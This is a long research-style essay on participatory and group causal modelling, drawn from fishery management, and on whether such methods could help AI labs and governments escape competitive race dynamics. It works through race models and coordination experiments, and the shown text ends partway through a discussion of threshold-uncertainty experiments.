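# Shared Causal Models of the AI Race: Can Mapping It Together Help Labs, Governments and Civil Society Coordinate on Safety?

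## How groups build a causal model together

Participatory modelling is a family of methods in which the people affected by a problem help build a model of it. The model can be a diagram, a computer simulation or a game. Researchers and consultants have used these methods for decades in companies and public agencies. They have also used them in disputes over fish, water and land, where each party's best move depends on what the others do.

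Developers of artificial intelligence describe their own situation in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported a similar view among leading American developers: a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no lab can risk slowing down alone. Labs can still take some steps unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explains that he committed it to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. But he thought common limits on the pace of progress would take coordination across the industry and then between states. Two months later, in *We Must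 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced further voluntary steps and still called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". It is unclear whether rivals in this position would coordinate more easily on safety if they first worked out together what drives the competition. Nearly all the experience with doing that comes from outside AI.

### Boats, catch and fish

Much of the practice of building causal models in groups is based on system dynamics, a way of modelling change over time that the engineer Jay Forrester began developing in the 1950s for problems of corporate policy. A system dynamics model has stocks, which are amounts that build up or run down (fish in a bay, boats in a harbour), and flows, the rates at which stocks fill or drain. In *Building the Fish Banks Model and Renewable Resource Depletion*, Whelan (1994) takes beginners through a small example based on a role-playing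 game in which teams run competing fishing companies.

The example has two stocks, fish and boats. Each year six fish hatch for every living one. The share that dies rises with crowding and catches up with the birth rate at 1,200 fish, so a population that nobody fishes settles there. Then the boats arrive:

*change in fish per year = births − deaths − (boats × catch per boat)*

The companies put a fifth of their profit into new boats at $300 each. A fish sells for $20, and a boat costs $250 a year to run:

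*new boats per year = 0.2 × (20 × boats × catch per boat − 250 × boats) ÷ 300*

The second line implies that the fleet grows whenever a boat lands more than 12.5 fish a year. In well-stocked waters a boat lands 25.

Many groups never write equations and stop at a causal loop diagram, in which signed arrows join the variables. A plus sign means that when the first variable goes up, the second ends up higher than it otherwise would have been; a minus sign means that it ends up lower. Where a chain of arrows returns to its starting point there is a feedback loop. If the number of minus signs in the loop is even (or zero), the loop is reinforcing, and a push in either direction comes back amplified. If the number is odd, the loop is balancing and counteracts the push. In the fishery the main ones are these:

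- Boats →(+) total catch →(+) profit →(+) boats. Reinforcing: success pays for more boats.
- Boats →(+) running costs →(−) profit →(+) boats. Balancing: a bigger fleet costs more to keep.
- Total catch →(−) fish →(+) catch per boat →(+) total catch. Balancing: heavy fishing makes fishing harder.

The third loop could protect the fish, but it works too late. Modern boats have sonar and come home almost full even when fish are getting scarce. In a run with ten boats, 1,000 fish and no breeding, the catch per boat falls by only 4% in the first year, while nearly a quarter of the fish disappear. After two years the catch per boat is down 10% and almost half the fish are gone. Whelan calls this a delay, though strictly the curve relating catch per boat to the number of fish is almost flat when fish are plentiful. Either way, the companies keep buying boats based on an out-of-date signal.

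The game's numbers are unrealistic, as Whelan admits, and only the pattern of behaviour matters. Thousands of people have played it, and Whelan reports that the companies end up far short of their possible profit every time because they fish the stock down too quickly. A company that sees the danger cannot be sure that its competitors see it too. Evidence from real fisheries suggests that better data would not be enough either. Dudley (2003), in *A Basis for Understanding Fishery Management Complexities*, points out that many seriously over-harvested fisheries are well studied, and attributes the over-harvesting to the complexity of the fisheries and of their management.

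### From a list of variables to a simulation

Group model building is participatory system dynamics done in facilitated workshops. *Group Model Building*, by Andersen, Vennix and colleagues, describes face-to-face meetings in which a client group takes part in every stage, from the first sketch to the decision. The practice developed from the 1980s on in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and Albany in New York State. At Albany, Andersen at first maintained that outsiders could not, even in principle, take part in formulating and coding a model. His colleague John Rohrbaugh proved him wrong in a series of pilot projects, for which the modelling team typically worked through the night.

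A project in Gloucester, Massachusetts, shows the steps. The town had lived for centuries on cod, haddock and other groundfish. With those stocks depleted and government limits tightening, a local development organisation wanted to build a factory to make surimi, a processed fish paste, from herring and mackerel. Otto and Struben describe the modelling unusually frankly in *The "standard method"* (2003), and later published the case in a journal as *Gloucester Fishery* (2004).

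**Choosing participants.** The modellers met with four people from the client organisation every two weeks for a fifteen-week semester. These four had different backgrounds but shared one project, so Gloucester is a good illustration of the procedure but a weak one of modelling among rivals. Participants must also have some power over the model. In *Group Model Building*, a review of such projects, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom exclude exercises in which people only operate a finished simulation, because their definition of participation requires that the client can change the model's structure.

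**Eliciting variables.** At the first meeting Otto and Struben asked only for variables, partly to keep the clients from jumping to solutions. They collected about sixty, then cut the list down and sorted it into three sectors: factory operations, the community and the fish. They also graphed how the clients expected income to change over time, with income from groundfish falling and income from herring and mackerel rising to replace it.

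**Drawing links and finding loops.** To explain the graphs, the modellers proposed eight causal stories and kept two after discussing them with the clients. One contained a reinforcing loop that ended in overshoot and collapse, as scarce groundfish made herring and mackerel more attractive to catch. Two balancing loops ran through the government, which would respond by controlling the permitted catch. Sustainability in this story came from the regulator, not from self-restraint by the industry. The work also showed that the plan assumed nobody would send out new groundfish trawlers to replace those refitted to catch herring. If somebody did, the refitting would not take pressure off the cod.

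The modellers then merged their loops into large diagrams, one for each sector, which they called "Spaghetti's". The clients could no longer follow the diagrams, so the modellers went back to the earlier sketches, argued about scope again, and settled on nine modules.

**Adding equations.** Each arrow now needs a formula, and some formulas are little more than a guess about the shape of a curve, such as how quickly a boat's catch falls as mackerel become scarcer. The Gloucester group drew a few of these curves by hand, fixing the extremes first and then filling in the middle. Time ran short, so the modellers presented the remaining curves ready-made for approval, and later doubted that the group had properly criticised them. Otto and Struben think modellers most easily lose their clients at this stage, because the mathematics is abstract and most of the building happens without the clients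 present.

**Simulating.** For the part of the model that dealt with fish stocks, the team invited specialists from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal fisheries science agency, which had a stake in the outcome. The meeting served as a check on the model and improved relations between the town and the agency. Once numbers appeared, clients who had been politely sceptical became "wildly enthusiastic" and began to treat the model as a "quantitative truth teller", so the modellers had to keep steering them from the numbers back to the patterns.

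**Testing policies.** The group changes a rule in the model, runs the model again and compares the results. Suppose the government in Whelan's small fishery model charges a landing fee of $5 a fish. The companies keep $15, a boat now breaks even at about 16.7 fish instead of 12.5, and the fleet stops growing while more fish are left. Publishing an exact count of the fish instead would change nothing in the model, because the companies invest out of their profits without looking at the stock. To test that policy, the group would first have to agree on what a company that knew the count would do, which may well be the hardest line of the model for rivals to write.

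### The companion modelling cycle

Companion modelling, or ComMod, came out of French research institutes for agriculture and the environment. Twelve of its practitioners signed a charter, Barreteau's *Our Companion Modelling Approach* (2003). Companion modellers prefer agent-based models, which simulate many individual actors following rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their actions. Whelan's model, by contrast, treats all the fishing companies as one. *Participatory Model Construction and Model Use in Natural Resource Management* (Bots and van Daalen, 2008) describes an agent-based model of land use in Texas, with landowners, developers, homeowners and government as separate agents. In that model, a landowner's decision to sell changes what a developer does next.

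Researchers start in the field by finding out who uses the resource, under what rules, and who is in conflict with whom. Aubert, Fourage and colleagues (2011) point out in *A stance justified by the needs of sustainable development* that the request for a project usually comes from particular parties, so the researchers have to look for everyone else with a stake, including people likely to object to the exercise. Mathevet, Antona and colleagues (2011), in *Contexts and dependencies in the ComMod processes*, review criticisms of participatory work in general, including that a process that ignores existing inequalities can give more power to those who already have it and let one party manipulate the rest. Companion modellers disagree about how to prevent this. Some want to study the local situation thoroughly before they invite anybody. Others consider any such study too subjective and incomplete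 to be much use, and let the participants define the situation as they go along.

Next the researcher builds a rough first model, which is mainly useful for exposing the researcher's own preconceptions. A role-playing game can then replace the model's equations with people. In a fishing game, the players might decide each season how many boats to send out and where, much as they do in the game behind Whelan's model, while the researchers watch how they decide and whom they copy or punish. Bots and van Daalen count such a game as a model in its own right. The researchers write the observed behaviour into an agent-based model as rules, so the group can run many more seasons than people would be willing to play.

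The participants then try out scenarios, such as a new management rule or new infrastructure, and argue about the results. Aubert and colleagues think people in a conflict find it easier to compromise over a picture of the future. The researchers then return to the field, where the participants' objections and questions lead to a revised model or a new one. Several rounds produce a family of models, and later models need not be more complicated than earlier ones. The charter does not set an order for using the tools. Its signatories mention geographic information systems and economic tools alongside games and simulations, and describe the approach as a scientific "posture" rather than a handbook.

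The signatories claim that their approach helps people understand a complex environment and make collective decisions about it. *Learning about interdependencies and dynamics* (Daré, van Paassen and colleagues, 2014) named nearly the same two uses a decade later. The signatories do not offer a "turn key" plan for managing a resource. Their work comes before technical decisions, and they leave calculations such as the size of a dam to others. They do not claim to cover the whole of a mediation, and they warn that a tool that helped in one place may not help in another. They also treat scientific opinion as one viewpoint among several and do not presume that the decision should move towards it.

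Barreteau and the other signatories ask for a doctrine that others can refute, with quantified monitoring of effects in the field from the start. They also write that the quality of the process leading to a choice matters, not the quality of the choice itself. These standards are in tension, because a fishery that collapsed after years of excellent discussion would be a failure by the first and possibly a success by the second.

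### Forecast or discussion aid

The two approaches overlap considerably in practice, but they began with different purposes. Group model builders usually have a client with a strategic problem, and they hope the group will leave with a shared view and a commitment to act on it. In *On Evaluating the Performance of Problem Structuring Methods*, Rouwette, Vennix and Felling (2007) find these two goals, consensus and commitment, across a range of related methods. Companion modellers assume that the parties hold different and perhaps incompatible values, all of them legitimate, and try to help them discuss their differences.

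The facilitator's role therefore differs between group model building and companion modelling. In group model building, a skilled facilitator runs the meeting. The Albany team divides the work among five roles, having learned from its first project that leading a discussion and building a model are separate jobs. Relying on this skill is a drawback, and Rouwette and colleagues report the complaint that such methods work only when their inventors run them. According to Aubert and colleagues, companion modellers do not call themselves mediators and say that the model fills that role. This claim is hard to accept entirely, since the same researchers help decide who takes part and word the original request. To their credit, they acknowledge this influence.

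Neither approach sets out to predict how many fish there will be in a given year, but group model building is closer to forecasting. Andersen and colleagues say its classical aim is a finished, calibrated simulation, though they concede that many projects stop before reaching it. They also cite Aldo Zagonel, who observed their sessions and noticed that groups switch between two attitudes to the same model. Sometimes people treat it as a small replica of the world outside, and sometimes as something they have made to understand one another. The Gloucester clients moved from the second attitude to the first in a single meeting. In companion modelling, the discussion is the purpose, and nobody expects the simulation to last beyond the next round of fieldwork.

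Bots and van Daalen sort modelling exercises more finely, by six purposes: clarifying arguments and values, research, design, strategic advice, mediation and democratisation. They add that sometimes it is better not to model at all. One programme for rural communities avoided modelling so that visiting experts would not impose their way of thinking on local people.

### An object both sides can work on

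When mediators ask parties what they want, parties who want incompatible things can get stuck. A causal model gives them something else to work on first. A boat owner who cares about jobs and a conservationist who cares about cod can both accept that more boats mean a larger catch and that a larger catch means fewer fish. They can put "jobs" and "cod" on the same diagram without deciding which matters more. Their disagreements are then about something fairly specific, such as whether an arrow belongs there or how steep a curve is, which they can sometimes check. In *Fishery Causal Loop Diagram*, Hsueh (2011) presents such a diagram for ocean conservation as one way of seeing the system and invites stakeholders to revise it together. He hopes this will help each of them make explicit their mental model, which is their own, often unstated picture of what causes what.

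Researchers call this a boundary object, meaning that people on both sides of a divide can use it while understanding it in their own way. The charter's signatories call it an "intermediary object", which means nearly the same thing. The Gloucester diagrams were an example, since they showed the factory's output on the same page as a variable named "community quality of living", the clients' phrase.

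One limit of this arrangement is that somebody decides what goes on the diagram, and a party whose main concern is missing has reason to reject the rest. Another is that setting aside a conflict of goals does not resolve it. The boat owner and the conservationist may agree on every arrow and then use the finished model to work out how much each stands to lose.

### Five levels of outcome

People who say that a modelling project "worked" can mean very different things by it. Rouwette and colleagues sorted the reported results of 81 cases by where they occurred: in individuals (a new insight, a commitment), in the group (better communication, consensus), in the organisation (changes to the system and their results) or in later use of the method. That scheme suits a project with a single client. In a dispute no one organisation is in charge, and a decision can easily come apart from its execution,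 so a finer scale is useful:

1. *Learning.* Participants understand the system, or one another, better than before.
2. *Agreement in the room.* The people present share a description of the problem or a preferred course of action.
3. *Formal decision.* A body with authority adopts a rule, a plan or a treaty.
4. *Implementation.* The parties do what the decision requires of them.
5. *Change in the resource or risk itself.* The fish recover or the river runs cleaner. For AI, the danger actually falls.

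Each level depends on people further from the workshop than those at the level before, and an effect can stop at any level. An outcome that a report doesn't mention may still have occurred. Rouwette and colleagues recorded an outcome as absent only when a report stated that it had not occurred, and left the entry blank when the report didn't mention it. The Gloucester project reached the first level and part of the second. The clients agreed on a problem statement and came to understand how quickly success with herring could lead the town to the limits of another stock. Otto and Struben wrote that the next step was to take that understanding to a wider audience. They did not report a decision on the factory or a change in the cod stock.

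## What a shared model could change in a race, in theory

In the signed arrows used for the fishery, an AI race has this loop at its centre:

*rival's progress →(+) threat we perceive →(+) our speed →(+) our progress →(+) threat the rival perceives →(+) rival's speed →(+) rival's progress*

The loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing. A lab that hears of a rival's advance speeds up, and the rival sees this as a threat and speeds up too, even if neither wanted to go faster. International relations scholars call a closely related loop the security dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) summarises Robert Jervis's account of it, in which states arm to protect themselves, other states feel threatened and respond, and all of them end up less secure.

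If the rival notices a slowdown and believes it, the slowdown should spread round the loop in the same way. There is also a balancing loop, in which speed raises the risk of a disaster that hits everybody, and that risk is a reason to slow down. Researchers mostly use formal models of AI races to work out when the second loop is strong enough to hold back the first.

The arrow from a rival's progress to perceived threat depends on beliefs about that progress, which can be wrong. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts the "missile gap" of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union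 had four. The misperception had clearly fed the race. But the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so misperception can't have been the only cause.

### When beliefs about the rival matter

A misperception problem is a failure to coordinate because the parties misunderstand the system or one another. In an incentive problem, each party gains by defecting even when everybody understands everything. A small example shows how close together the two can be. Two labs each choose whether to pace themselves or to race, and the numbers are what one lab gets:

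| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will pace. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. If both labs put the chance at 60%, they both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paced. If something raised both estimates to 70%, they would pace. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and settle for rabbits when they doubt one another.

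If the payoff from racing alone rises to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the two labs could build a perfect model of their race, agree on every arrow in it, and still race. Dasdan states the general rule that if each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, and everyone would be better off if all cooperated, a single play of the game has just one equilibrium (a set of choices where no player gains by changing only their own), in which everyone defects.

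So it matters a good deal whether the number is 3 or 5. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out what this depends on. Suppose a joint pause is worth 0 to each side, winning with a safe AI is worth *W*, and a disaster costs *D*. A side that builds alone, with a chance *q* of disaster, can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is worse than a joint pause once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The post concludes that an agreement to pause would then not strictly need enforcement, though each side would still need assurance that the other was complying.

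This makes the two kinds of problem harder to separate, because *q* is an estimate. Two labs that think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that put the chance of disaster at 5%, are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a joint model persuaded both that the chance was 15%, they would be in a stag hunt, even though only their beliefs had changed. The model could also lower their estimate, for example to 2%.

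A better estimate of the danger will not solve every incentive problem, though. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving artificial general intelligence has negative expected value. The remedies it discusses, such as consolidation, limits on resources and commitment devices, change the game the firms are playing.

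Formal theory explains little about how shared beliefs about the danger would form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It treats the harm from an unaligned system as an objective fact and leaves the countries' differing beliefs about it for later work. The models below make similar simplifications, so they hold fixed much of what a modelling workshop would try to change.

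### How much safety the leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everybody gets 0. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

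Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by some margin. How high a level of safety *s* can the leader choose?

1. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety below *s* − lead.
2. If it overtakes, it gets slightly less than *s* − lead, the chance that its own AI works. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − lead > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ *e*.
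4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it goes up to that point and no further.

*winner's safety = min(1, lead ÷ enmity)*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity drops to 0.2 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%.

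The runner-up's choice keeps the leader from being any safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose own model contains this one as a limiting case, give the runner-up's safety as 1 − *e* times the leader's. At an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up's safety is 0.1 and the leader's is 0.2. That difference exactly offsets the leader's 0.1 lead, so their scores are level. If the leader were any safer, it would lose the race, so the risk stays at 80% even though nobody in the model has misunderstood anything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point gradually, as each reduces its precautions in response to the others. This is the same escalation loop as before, but with safety falling instead of speed rising.

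### Why knowing more can make things worse

The same model has a result that ought to worry anyone who wants rivals to pool what they know. Before the race, chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
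|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position can gain only a little chance of winning by cutting safety, and it takes on extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. When both teams' capabilities are public, teams that are nearly level know it and cut their precautions sharply. Teams that are far apart can be more careful, but safety can't go above 1, so the safety gained in those races doesn't make up for the safety lost in close ones.

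When a team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that gamble. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which quickly becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. Near-ties become rare more slowly, so full information is safer in the first row and more dangerous in the second.

The teams in all three columns, however, know the rules, the payoffs and the enmity perfectly, and lack only information about who is ahead. A causal map doesn't have to include that information. Two labs could agree that a narrow lead squeezes out testing without either revealing how narrow the lead currently is. The paradox would start to apply if the group went on to a calibrated simulation, since somebody would then ask for the figures.

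### What later models change

In the Armstrong race, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter they call decisiveness, which sets how reliably a small lead in performance produces a win. In their main simulation, full information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, full information is safer because cutting corners does too little to improve the chance of winning.

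They illustrate the dangerous case with Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch of October 1957 showed how close the race was, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Their example of low decisiveness is early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. When the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily and accepted more risk.

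How decisive the race is remains partly a matter of opinion, which makes it a good subject for a joint model. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, though they leave that case for future research. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, drop the assumption that teams calculate an equilibrium. Their players copy whoever is doing well, and choose between SAFE development, at speed 1 and some cost, and UNSAFE development, which is faster and cheaper but may end in a setback that wipes out the player's gains. When the big prize is close, the outcome depends on the speed advantage and the probability of a setback. At an UNSAFE speed of 1.5 there are three zones:

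- Below a probability of about 0.33, unsafe development is better for the players as a group, and it is what they end up doing. They collect prizes one and a half times as fast and seldom lose them.
- Above about 0.78, safe development is better and the players choose it.
- Between the two, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play spreads. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, whereas two safe players have to share it.

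If the prize is far off, the smaller gains along the way matter more, and safe players often take over. Two labs that disagree about timelines or the chance of a setback may therefore disagree about which game they are in, and a joint model could reveal that disagreement. It would help less in the middle zone, where even labs that agreed on every number would drift towards unsafe development unless something else held them back.

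Firms in a real race can also watch one another and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and a universal race is not. In between, both outcomes are equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing except at the very edge of that range. As in the 4-3-2-0 table, though, a firm can't bring about pacing alone. In one worked case, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

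Openness has a different effect here than in Armstrong's race, where teams choose their safety level once, so news about a rival can only tempt or frighten them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a slowdown or a breach. But if firms can hide new internal models until deployment, one that cheats builds up a lead before its rival can react, and the lead grows with the delay. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten it, which is the sort of access Amodei has promised at Anthropic.

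*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, studies how trust affects a race between two firms that can each stop for good. Trust here means the belief that the rival is rational and not a "crazy type" that never stops. Suppose the race is so risky that each firm would stop immediately if the other did. With low trust, the firms race until disaster. With middling trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling trust, faster detection of a rival's stop can remove the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

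### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Firms may find it easier to agree on terms while they are uncertain who will win the race, because none of them yet has a lead to protect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this idea by adding a pledge to the Armstrong race that requires the winner to give a share of the prize to good causes. The pledge takes effect only if every firm signs. It works like a reduction in enmity because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

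Suppose two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1 pledge the entire prize to causes that each values at three-quarters of what the prize would be worth in its own hands. They then have nothing to race for, so the winner is fully safe and each firm gets 0.75 whoever wins. Without the pledge, the risk of disaster is 42% and each firm can expect about 0.44, so both should sign. But if they learn their capabilities first, a leader that is more than 0.375 ahead would rather keep the prize, because it is already safe enough to expect more than 0.75. In this example, that happens 39% of the time.

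But the argument for agreeing early is weaker than it looks. Bova and colleagues find that the range of pledges acceptable to every firm is often wider once capabilities are public, and that firms rarely want to withdraw from an early pledge when they learn more. The race is most dangerous when the firms turn out to be nearly level, and even the leader then has a lot to gain from reducing the danger. A more practical worry is that the winner might not pay, because a firm that builds a transformative AI may be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

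### Four routes from a shared model to restraint

These models suggest four ways in which building a causal model together might make rivals more cautious.

A shared model could most obviously change a race by *correcting beliefs*. The exercise might convince a lab that its rival is less of a threat than it had thought, or that the danger is greater. This helps only if someone holds a mistaken belief that speeds up the race. The case for this route would be weaker if participants' estimates barely moved, or if they moved towards thinking that disaster is unlikely or that a narrow lead decides everything. It would also be weaker if the parties already understood the loop, and the labs' public talk of a prisoner's dilemma suggests that some of them do.

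Rivals could also gain *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two labs may each have privately concluded that racing is reckless and still race, because neither knows that the other has reached the same conclusion. People who build a model in one room can watch one another accept it. To measure the effect, researchers could ask each party before and after the workshop how likely the others are to pace, which is *p* in the payoff example. This route fails if people change their own minds but not their expectations of their rivals, if the people in the room can't speak for those who decide, or if a slowdown would take too long to detect. Laboratory games about fisheries and dangerous thresholds can test some of this.

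*Lowering enmity* has a large effect in the Armstrong formula, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity can be high either because the parties are old rivals or because the technology would do the loser serious harm. Months of joint work might soften old rivalry, but they would do little about the harm, and a good map could even make it more vivid. A map also cannot settle what a state intends. In the signalling games of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a leading state tries to show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but only the leading state knows whether that is true. If the parties used friendlier language after a workshop but still thought losing would be just as bad, that would be evidence against this route.

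The last route is *revealing new options*. It has the best chance against a true prisoner's dilemma, because a new option can change the payoffs and bring that 5 back down to 3. The windfall pledge is one example. *The IAEA Solution* analyses another, a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The route fails if the group produces only ideas already in circulation, or if a party would still gain by breaking the new arrangement. Researchers devised both examples without having the rivals build a model together, so a good idea from a workshop would not by itself show that the workshop was necessary.

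## Laboratory and field experiments

In the race models, players already understand the game. Experiments test what people do when they have to work it out for themselves. Participants manage a simplified fishery or play a game about a shared danger, and experimenters change one condition for some of them and compare the results.

### Overfishing with no rivals

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, tested whether people would overfish even without competitors. He asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to each manage their own copy of the same simulated fish stock. The stock had never been fished, and each player had exclusive rights to it, so any fish they left would still be theirs the next year. In the game behind Whelan's model, a company that holds back leaves fish for its competitors. Moxnes's players had no competitors, but they still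 ended up with 60% too much fishing capacity on average and a stock 15% below its best level.

Moxnes argues that the players probably overinvested because they misperceived the feedback in the system. He compared them with the best possible policy and did not have a second group fishing against rivals. The experiment therefore suggests that misperception alone can cause overinvestment, even among people who know the industry, but it can't show how much of the overfishing in a real, shared fishery comes from misperception and how much from competition.

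In an earlier experiment, Moxnes (1996), in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, had people set reindeer quotas in a district where overgrazing had already stripped most of the lichen that reindeer eat. They all set the quotas too high, which Moxnes attributes to static mental models. Suppose, for example, that the herd eats 10 units of lichen a year and the remaining lichen grows back by 6. A manager with this kind of model may cut the herd until it eats only 8 units and expect some recovery, since 8 is less than 10. But the lichen still shrinks by 2 units, leaving less to regrow from the next year.

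These are pure misperception problems. Nobody gained from the mistakes, so showing the players the missing feedback would have helped them. Rivals are harder to help, because they may understand the danger and still want somebody else to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

### Knowing where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied that situation with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. They didn't tell the players that the experiment was about climate policy. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither the proposals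 nor the pledges were binding.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Eight of them reached it, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than promised. Another ten groups knew only that a computerised wheel would pick the threshold after they had contributed, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. Nine of these groups gave so little that they were certain to lose the money, and the tenth had a 93% chance of losing it. Groups gave 151 chips on average when they knew the threshold and 77 when they didn't. Players who didn't know it had pledged slightly more (15.8 chips each, against 14.7), but 82% of them broke their pledges.

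Barrett and Dannenberg also varied what the players knew about the size of the loss. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When both were uncertain, only three of ten groups reduced their chance of a loss, and none got it below 80%. Groups therefore cooperated without knowing how large the loss would be, but only when they knew the threshold that triggered it.

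The payoffs explain most of this. If everybody knows that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each, the tenth player can save €6 by giving nothing, but then loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the extra €0.05, that player gets back only €0.20 from a €1 chip, while the group as a whole gets €2, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Telling them the threshold turns the game into something like a stag hunt.

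The same reasoning gives a cut-off for how much uncertainty the players can tolerate:

*widest range that can sustain cooperation = loss ÷ (price of an expensive chip − its €0.05 return) = 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips*

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five versions of the game, each played by ten groups. The first and last rows below match the 2012 results and seem to come from the same sessions, so the two samples shouldn't be added together.

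| Threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the third row, where the range was only five chips wider on each side, every group suffered the loss.

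In these games, players had one chance to contribute and got no new information during the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If a group contributed less than the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest were told that it could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of these groups got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

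| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

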